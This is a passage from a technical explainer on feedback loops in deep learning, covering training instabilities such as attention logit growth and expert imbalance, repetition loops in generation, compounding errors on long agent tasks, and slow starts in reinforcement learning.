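*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the zigzag path of the weights with a smooth path through its middle, called the central flow. The central flow accurately predicts the course of training over long periods, including the effect of the oscillations, but it is feasible to compute only for small networks and becomes less accurate at high learning rates.

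Farid found a more complicated edge of stability in a small one-layer transformer. He trained it by full-batch gradient descent at 56 learning rates, with three seeds for each. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final sharpness had a median of 1.07 times the threshold of 2/η. In the 26 of these runs that he examined more closely, between two and six directions had curvatures above 2/η at the same time, but the average curvature along the training steps was within 0.2 per cent of 2/η. The steepest direction changed almost completely from one step to the next, so no single direction remained the steepest for long enough to make training diverge.

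Training did not fail at a clean threshold in the learning rate. With one seed, a run at 1.68 diverged while another at 2.47 trained successfully. The type of optimiser matters too. *The Road Taken* (2026) found that with AdaGrad, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, the curvature settled at 1.4 to 21 times the predicted threshold, depending on the learning rate.

Language models train on small random batches, usually with a variant of Adam, so the 2/η threshold does not apply directly. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulations to test whether training was at the edge. They took a saved version of a model, held the curvature of its loss fixed, corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated further training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation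 stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

The test covered more than 3,000 saved versions of models with 43 to 787 million weights. Training was often at the edge, but it left the edge when the learning rate became low enough or when the batches were small. In runs with a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, the rate in use was about ten times the threshold at which the frozen-curvature model predicted instability. Those runs ended with a higher loss but did not explode as the simulation did. Exceeding the calculated threshold is therefore a poor predictor of whether a run will fail.

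### A loss spike with two weights

The two-weight network from the section on layers shows how a spike can end by itself. Farid uses a version that Lewkowycz and colleagues introduced in 2020, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The minima are the points where w₁w₂ = 1, which form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which has its lowest value, 2, at w₁ = w₂ = 1.

With η = 0.95 the threshold is 2.11. Training from w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4 goes as follows.

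| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 1.67 |
| End | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 2.01 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps, then the weights settle in a flatter part of the valley. Very small steps would have kept w₁² − w₂² at its initial value of 2.4 and ended at a curvature of 3.12, which is too high for this learning rate. A large step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error w₁w₂ − 1. This difference changes most when the error is largest, so the spike moves the weights to the flatter region. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this a catapult.

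After a catapult, training can settle only where the valley is flat enough. If η is above 1, the threshold of 2/η is below 2, so no point in the valley is stable. The example also lacks the steady rise in sharpness that brings real networks back to the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that models like this often end with sharpness well below the threshold. They constructed a different simple function whose final sharpness is just below 2/η, as in larger networks.

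### Runaway attention logits

An attention head multiplies queries and keys to compute its scores, or attention logits, so queries and keys amplify each other's learning as two layers do. Both can therefore keep growing as long as sharper attention reduces the loss. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), earlier work found that the largest logit rises steadily in such cases, often almost linearly, until attention becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike.

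The effect on attention is much less gradual. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and equals −Σ p ln p for attention weights p. Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 tokens, and one token's logit exceeds the others by a gap g.

| Gap g | Share of attention on that token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 13% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 15 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

Most of the fall in entropy happens as the gap grows from 5 to 10. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that entropy collapse and unstable training occur together. They also proved that a head's lowest possible entropy falls almost exponentially as its weights allow larger logits.

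Concentrated attention can destabilise training, even though a saturated softmax passes on very little gradient. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, softmax is not saturated between them, and the gradient on the query is proportional to the difference between their keys, which may have become very large. A small update can also have a large effect. If the logits are near 1,000, a 1 per cent change in one of them shifts it by 10, enough to move almost all the attention from one token to another.

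Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the problem in small models by raising the learning rate. Attention logits grew and the loss diverged at two model sizes that differed by a factor of about a thousand. Normalising the queries and keys prevented this and allowed a model with 1.2 billion weights to train at a learning rate of 0.3. Developers can therefore study this failure without paying for a large run. The paper also reproduces a second instability, in the network's output logits.

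### Limits on queries and keys

Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key to a fixed size before multiplying them. In a head with 128 dimensions, where every vector has a root-mean-square size of 1, the usual division by √128 limits the logits to 11.3. But the network usually learns an extra scaling factor, which can grow. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables. Without normalisation, growth in the attention scale led to abrupt rises in the gradient and the loss. With normalisation, the learned factors still grew and the gradient rose later, although the loss stayed nearly constant. Normalisation can also slow training, which took 34 per cent longer with it in *YuLan-Mini* (2024).

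The Chinese company Moonshot AI took another approach for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. 苏剑林 (Jianlin Su, 2025), in *QK-Clip*, recounts that its developers had trained a model with 16 billion weights using the Muon optimiser, but met runaway logits when they went beyond 100 billion. QK-clip leaves the attention calculation alone and changes the weights after each training step. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) gives the rule, in which S_max is a head's largest recent logit and τ is a chosen limit:

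γ = min(1, τ/S_max)

In an ordinary attention head, the program multiplies both the query and the key weights by √γ, which multiplies the logits by γ. With a limit of τ = 100, a head whose largest logit is 400 has γ = 1/4, so the program halves both sets of weights. It leaves heads below the limit unchanged. The method is negative feedback that acts only above a threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

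"Controlling changes to attention logits" tested QK-clip with limits of 30 and 100, and neither prevented instability at a learning rate of 0.03. The paper proposes controlling how much the logits change at each step as well as how large they become.

Newer methods treat each attention head separately. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which a few heads developed very large logits even though the developers normalised the queries and keys. The normalisation covered all the heads in a layer together, so it limited only their combined size across heads. The Muon optimiser also updated the heads as one matrix. Normalising each head separately suppressed the growth. Kimi K2's successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), uses a variant called Per-Head Muon.

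### Causes of spikes in large runs

Growth in attention logits is the best-supported cause of spikes and divergence, because researchers have changed it directly and compared the results. The NCP-ArchPreview tests used the configuration of a model with 7 billion weights and kept the other training settings the same. *DriveZero* (2026) similarly found that clipping at a limit of 1,000 removed the loss spikes from a model for self-driving cars.

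*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) intervened in two low-precision training runs that were already starting to fail. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. A different correction, made inside softmax at the same point in training, left the losses at 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the attention scores also worked, but only if the cap reduced the gradient flowing back to the queries and keys. This suggests that the gradient is the damaging part of the feedback loop, though the main comparison had only two seeds.

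The evidence is less direct at the largest scale. A mid-sized model that Moonshot trained with plain Muon diverged after its logits passed 1,000, but there is no comparable run without clipping for the trillion-weight Kimi K2. Large logits are also not always a sign of instability. *MUON-RT* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in a finished Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The largest logit stayed within 1 per cent of its original value during further training, so clipping was unnecessary.

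The evidence that excessive curvature causes spikes in large runs is weaker. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked the sharpness, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, of transformers with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. At a high learning rate, the two larger models diverged as their sharpness surged, while the smallest trained stably. This timing fits the theory, but something else could have raised both the sharpness and the loss.

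They then tried to control the sharpness by starting with half the layers switched off and gradually switching them on. The table gives the perplexity of a model with 1 billion weights on three collections of text. The peak learning rate was 0.008, twenty times a commonly used value.

| Method | FineWeb | DCLM | OLMo-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Diverged | 165.6 | Diverged |
| Query-key normalisation | 49.9 | 61.6 | Diverged |
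| QK-clip | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| Smooth cap on attention logits | 51.4 | 43.4 | Diverged |
| Gradually added layers | 25.0 | 22.6 | 18.5 |

The failures on OLMo-Mix suggest that attention logits are not the only cause of divergence, at least at this learning rate. Adding layers gradually changes more than the sharpness, so its success does not establish that sharpness caused the divergence. Because the learning rate was set deliberately high, the table is also a poor guide to which remedy works best in normal training.

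Older remedies are even less informative about what causes loss spikes. When Google's PaLM had spikes, its developers went back to an earlier saved version and skipped some of the data, which changed both the examples and the path of the weights. Farid considers it an open question whether spikes in large runs are catapults, crossings of the stability threshold or escapes from one valley into another. Rounding errors, which produced spikes in the grokking experiments, are another possible cause.

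### Experts that attract all the data

Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 have another positive feedback loop. A router scores the feed-forward components in a layer, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training and becomes more useful, so training raises its scores and it receives still more tokens. An expert that receives none gets no gradient from the text and cannot improve.

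A simplified model with two experts shows how a small advantage grows. Let g be the difference in their scores and p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) the favoured expert's share of the tokens. If the difference grows in proportion to the difference in training, then

dg/dt = k(2p − 1),

where k is the strength of the feedback. An equal split is a resting point, but an unstable one. With k = 1, a share of 51 per cent grows to 60 per cent after 4.6 units of time, 90 per cent after 8.4 and 99 per cent after 11.

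Adding a term to the loss that penalises uneven use of the experts can counter this. A common choice is proportional to N Σ f_i P_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. With eight experts, this expression equals 1 if all have equal shares and 8 if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. However, the penalty can push a token away from the expert that would predict it best.

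Another method leaves the loss unchanged and subtracts a correction b from an overloaded expert's score when choosing where to send a token. If b grows at the rate κ(2p − 1), the difference that determines the choice is g − b, which changes at the rate

d(g − b)/dt = (k − κ)(2p − 1).

The equal split is stable when κ is greater than k, that is, when the correction responds faster than the advantage grows. A correction that is much too strong can overshoot at each update, as a large step does in a steep valley. *Kimi K3* balances its experts without a penalty in the loss.

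Balancing remains difficult in very sparse models, where each token uses only a small fraction of the experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports a particular problem with the first mixture-of-experts layer when developers use Muon. It cites a method that borrows from the controllers in industrial thermostats, and other work on "silent expert death". An expert can fall out of use without a spike in the loss, because the remaining experts take over its tokens. Developers therefore have to monitor each expert's share of the tokens as well as the loss.

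## A model that reads its own output

Because each token a model generates becomes part of its next input, one unlucky draw influences every later prediction. During most of its training, the model continues text that somebody else wrote, so it gets little practice at continuing its own mistakes.

### Repetition loops

Small language models often get stuck repeating a sentence, especially under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a transformer with 750 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles. Only about 0.02 per cent of the sentences in those articles repeat the one before, so the model was not simply imitating its training text.

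Researchers took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, from books and from a generator of random words, and gave a language model each sentence repeated 100 times in a row. More than 90 per cent of a sentence's tokens were more probable on its second appearance than on its first. The average probability kept rising with further repeats, then levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

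Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. An induction circuit does this, although they did not look for one in their network. Each copy gives the model another example to copy, which is positive feedback, and the ceiling is saturation.

Training can add an opposing feedback. Xu and colleagues trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that rewarded it for making each repeat less probable than the last. The model then repeated itself much less, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse.

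### The chance of leaving a loop

Farid calculated how long such a loop lasts. As long as the model stays in the loop, its input is known exactly, and so are its logits. At each position, the token that continues the loop leads every other token y by some gap Δ_y, and the chance of staying in the loop is

1 / (1 + Σ_y e^(−Δ_y/T)).

At a low sampling temperature T, the chance that the model leaves the loop during one cycle is about e^(−D/T), where D is the smallest gap in that cycle. Chemists know this formula as the Arrhenius law, in which D is the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react.

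Farid ran GPT-2 with greedy decoding on 40 prompts, and 37 of the outputs ended in a loop, with a median loop length of 23 tokens. The median D grew from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Curves fitted to the individual loops levelled off at a median D of 4.2. The table shows what these values of D imply at T = 0.5.

| Smallest gap D | e^(−D/T) | Chance of leaving, with three chances per cycle |
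|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (second cycle) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 2.33 (sixth cycle) | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| 4.2 (final level) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

The simple formula is accurate only when D is much larger than T, and it assumes there is only one way to leave the loop. The last column uses the version that Farid fitted to GPT-2, 1 − (1 + e^(−D/T))^(−3), which treats each cycle as three chances to leave. With either formula, the model will probably leave within the first few cycles or stay for a very long time. At the final level, leaving takes about 1,500 cycles on average, or 34,000 tokens for a loop of 23 tokens. At T = 1, the chance of leaving per cycle would be 0.04, about 65 times as high.

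### Why every loop ends in principle

Because D saturates, the chance of leaving the loop in any given cycle never falls below some positive number r. The chance of still being in the loop after N cycles is at most (1 − r)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. If D instead grew by a fixed amount in every cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink so fast that the model might never leave.

An intermediate case has a sharp threshold. If D grew as γ ln c, where c is the cycle number and γ is a constant, the chance of leaving the loop in each cycle would fall as c^(−γ/T). The sum of these chances over all cycles is finite only when T is below γ, so the model could stay in the loop forever at temperatures below γ but would always leave eventually at γ or above.

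Farid found that a saturating curve fitted best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. These fits alone are only moderate evidence for saturation, but logits are bounded in practice, so the gap cannot grow forever.

Real text has a length limit, which is why long runs still get stuck. The temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting N cycles is roughly

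T_half = D_∞ / ln(mN / ln 2),

where D_∞ is the final gap and m is the number of ways out that have this gap. For GPT-2, the median T_half fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. A thousand times more text thus lowers the temperature needed to escape by only 40 per cent. The boundary between getting stuck and escaping looks like a threshold in temperature, but its position depends on how long the program lets the model write.

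Larger models form deeper loops, at least up to 1 billion weights:

| Pythia model | Median final gap | Median T_half for 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 |

### A narrow range of coherent text

Raising the temperature ends loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. If one sensible token leads each of 50,000 unsuitable ones by 12 logits, the chance of drawing an unsuitable token is 0.01 per cent at T = 0.6, 1.5 per cent at T = 0.8 and 23 per cent at T = 1. A text of 200 tokens would then contain almost no unsuitable tokens at T = 0.6 but dozens at T = 1.

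To find the range between the two failures, Farid had GPT-2 write 120 continuations of 200 tokens at each of 12 temperatures. He counted a text as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95 per cent of human passages did, and as incoherent if another language model scored it as more surprising than 90 per cent of those passages. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82 per cent at T = 0.8 and was below 25 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.9. For a typical prompt, only two of the 12 temperatures gave coherent text, and for two of the 40 prompts none did. The smaller Pythia model peaked at the same temperature, at 71 per cent. The larger Pythia models gave coherent text over a wider range of temperatures, despite their deeper loops. These measures do not test meaning, so a fluent text that makes no sense would count as coherent.

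Automatic temperature control did little better than a fixed setting. Raising the temperature whenever a loop was detected cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68 to 6 per cent at T = 0.3, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. A controller that adjusted the temperature continuously produced at most 83 per cent coherent text. Farid attributes this to the repeated sentences, which remain in the input and keep making further repetition more likely, while the controllers change only the randomness of the next draw.

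Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also get stuck at low temperatures. Farid gave 18 mathematical word problems to Qwen3-0.6B, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for each. The model reached an answer to 28 per cent of them at T = 0.2, 61 per cent at 0.6 and 22 per cent at 1.0. At 0.2 it kept rephrasing the same step, though it never repeated itself exactly, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

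### Errors on long tasks

A model can also write varied, fluent text and still fail because one early mistake spoils the rest. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps half the time, where

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. The formula is the same as for exact-match scoring, but here the whole task actually fails. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in single-step accuracy can therefore hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

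The task used to test whether p stays constant required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5 per cent per turn would give that result, but the model did better than that on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen afterwards.

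Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs are harder in themselves. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained wrong answers. Hiding older turns from one model made it more accurate, as expected if its past mistakes were causing new ones.

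With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 no longer showed the effect. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right result rather than to produce the most probable continuation. They may also approach each turn afresh because they do not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting models to check their earlier answers helped less, and some made new errors while checking.

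Reasoning also let models complete longer calculations in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models failed to add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If errors were independent, these results would mean about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Self-conditioning probably matters outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures that other researchers had annotated on three tests of AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. They judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though such judgements are subjective.

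### How self-correction changes the formula

When Sinha and colleagues measure H, they count a task as failed at the first mistake. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it cannot shorten H measured this way. It matters when a model can still recover from its mistakes.

Suppose that an agent catches a share c of its mistakes before they do any lasting harm. Only the remaining mistakes ruin the task, so

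H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, H is 693 steps instead of 69. Catching nine in ten mistakes increases H as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would.

If the agent can repair a mistake at any later time, the curve has a different shape. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at each step and ρ the chance of getting back on track. The share of runs on track settles at ρ/(ρ + ε), however long the task is. For ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 91 per cent. Longer tasks are then harder only because the agent has more chances to make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

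Self-conditioning works against repair. If every uncorrected mistake causes a new ones per step, on average, the expected number m of uncorrected mistakes changes at each step by

ε + (a − ρ)m.

When a is smaller than ρ, m settles at ε/(ρ − a). With the same ε and ρ as before, that is 0.2 mistakes for a = 0.05 and 1 mistake for a = 0.09. When a is larger than ρ, the mistakes multiply until nearly every step is wrong. Near this threshold, which is like the one for the microphone and loudspeaker, a small improvement in self-correction could make an agent suddenly reliable on long tasks. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that a is positive for models without reasoning, but they do not provide values of a and ρ for real agents.

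### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how well agents handle long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

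Such growth does not require a sudden change in the models. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The time horizon is then a half-life, and the horizon for 80 per cent success is about a third as long. For a model with a horizon of 27 hours, this gives 8.7 hours at 80 per cent and 23 minutes at 99 per cent. The horizon doubles each time the failure rate halves. At 3.6 months per doubling, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length would take 16 months to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

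Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, which self-correction might cause. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show whether the rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 2 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 0.1. Overall success drops to 52 per cent for one-hour tasks, but only to 42 per cent for two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures.

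Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, an agent succeeds in both of two separate runs of a one-hour task as often as in one run of a two-hour task with the same rate. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run succeeds more often, and if it rises, less often. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found evidence against a falling rate for the five leading models in an earlier release. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate would fit self-conditioning, but the same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for AI.

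Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then increases steadily. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A jump in the horizon within the lower range can come from a modest improvement in the model. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

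### Collapse on harder puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They reported that accuracy collapsed to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size (in the Tower of Hanoi, a certain number of disks), and they interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

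The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so even a constant error rate makes success fall steeply:

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.999 | Success if p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Success falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the number of moves grows 22-fold, which takes only four or five extra disks. If a model makes a tenth as many errors, the whole curve shifts by 3.3 disks. Sinha and colleagues favour this explanation because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, which fits the same explanation.

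Two features of the test made the collapse look worse. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, but a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 at ten tokens per move. Another puzzle asked for a way to take pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet the scoring counted every answer as a failure. Alex Lawsen raised both objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and reported that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks. That shows they knew the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

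The token limit does not explain failures at ten disks, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens, unless a model uses the remaining tokens for reasoning. A constant error rate also does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed. They may have been giving up on long solutions, which would make accuracy fall more steeply than compounding errors alone would. The results show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long solutions, but they are weak evidence of a limit on reasoning.

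### Losing track of a changing world

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, report a collapse that is harder to explain by compounding errors. Their agents moved objects between rooms, found routes through locked doors or combined software tools. The model kept a written description of the current situation, used it to choose each action and then updated it, so it was again reading its own output. A simulator recorded the true situation for comparison.

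In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all 100 attempts when it had to track 5 rooms, containers and items, and in none of the 100 attempts at each setting with 20 or more. A constant error rate per item can't explain such a steep fall. Perfect success at 5 implies at most about 0.03 fatal errors per attempt, and complete failure at 20 implies at least 3.5. The number of fatal errors per attempt must therefore have grown more than a hundredfold while the number of things to track grew fourfold. This means that fatal errors grew at least roughly as the 3.4th power of the number of things to track.

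This steep drop could still be part of a smooth curve. The main experiment doubled the number of things at each step, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, so it took few measurements within the drop. A finer scan placed the drop at about 14. Every attempt was limited to 40 actions, so agents may have failed some larger puzzles by running out. Song and Cai found that the limit affected success.

In 71 to 78 per cent of the failed attempts analysed, the description became badly wrong before the agent tried an impossible action, typically two steps earlier. This order is to be expected, because the agent was designed to choose its actions from the description. A stronger test would be to correct the description partway through and see whether the agent recovered.

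The evidence for a general law is weaker. Song and Cai chose the object-moving puzzle for their main tests after a pilot study, partly because it met their condition of a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring difficulty levels. The puzzle was therefore likely to show a sharp fall, although the other two tasks also had regions of success and failure. Song and Cai say that stronger models collapse later, but GPT-4o-mini collapsed at about 19 things and the larger GPT-4o at about 16.

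Song and Cai use "phase transition" to mean a large drop between neighbouring points on their grid, and explicitly do not claim one in the physicist's sense. Their results show that an agent's success can fall much faster than independent errors would predict. They do not establish whether the cause is feedback from a faulty description, a limit on how much the model can track, or the limit on actions.

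## A model that trains on its own output

When developers train a model on text it has written, its output changes its weights, so a mistake in one text can affect what it writes later. Developers set up this loop deliberately in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The loop can also arise by accident, when text from one model ends up in the training data of a later one.

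### Two actions and one reward

Suppose a model chooses between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns nothing. The probability p of the rewarded action is also the average reward, and its slope with respect to the gap between the two logits is p(1 − p). Training that follows this gradient widens the gap at the rate p(1 − p), so p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) is the strength of the training signal, which is weak when the model hardly ever tries the rewarded action or already picks it almost every time. The other factor of p(1 − p) is the sensitivity of softmax. It takes 1,000 units of time for p to grow from 0.1 to 10 per cent, 27 to grow from 10 to 90 per cent, and another 1,000 to grow from 90 to 99.9 per cent. Attention on a useful token grows by the same equation.

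*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives this growth law for a simplified language model that first selects a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. In that model, p is the total probability of all the strategies that work.

Learning can start even more slowly when there are more than two actions. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that a model can get trapped near a mediocre action. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model picks them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.099. The mediocre action earns slightly more than the average of 0.451, and the model picks it far more often than the best action, so its logit grows about 80 times as fast. The probability of the best action therefore falls at first. Mei and Osband weight each update by both how well the action did and how surprising it was,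 and prove that a limiting form of this rule removes the trap in simple choice problems.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO, a method that samples a group of G attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group's average. In the common version, attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

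and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table applies this to groups of 16 attempts, with 48 problems in each training step.

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups per step |
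|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 39 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 48 |
| 0.99 | 15% | 7 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold success rate below which most groups produce no gradient. The threshold is about 4 per cent for groups of 16 and about 8 per cent for groups of eight. In the paper's experiments, 85 per cent of groups produced no gradient at the worst point of training.

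The threshold is gradual because the model still learns from rare successes. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes. With very large groups, this division changes the growth law to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), and the success rate takes 58 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent instead of 1,000. Learning becomes practically impossible only when the model is unlikely to succeed even once in the whole run. A run of 1,000 steps like those in the table includes 768,000 attempts, so at a success rate of one in ten million it would probably produce no successes.

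The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of such groups kept growing during training, and its method draws new problems until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. Groups in which every attempt fails may be the more serious problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and relative performance. The failed groups may not have caused the poor performance, since a weaker model also fails more often.

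### Sudden success after hundreds of steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems that tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. One family of problems comes from Manufactoria, a computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. A typical task was to accept only robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours.

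Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, though its average success rate could still have been about 0.02 per cent. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test case, the model did not improve. They then gave partial credit for each test case passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps, then stalled with almost no complete solutions.

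They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1 per cent of problems, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. The growth law for two actions predicts a curve of this shape, in which the rise from 0.5 to 10 per cent takes seven times as long as the rise from 10 to 90. Here the all-or-nothing score is also the training signal, so it affects how the model learns as well as how sharp the jump looks.

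The length of the wait depended on how often successful attempts appeared in training. Putting earlier successes back into the training groups made the jump come sooner. Adding feedback about failed test cases made it come even sooner but made training less stable. Partial credit did not always work, and on a harder family of Manufactoria problems the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero throughout.

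Related problems could replace partial credit if they required a similar method. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape led to near-complete mastery of the original task, but practice on treating the tape as a binary number did not, although it was about equally hard.

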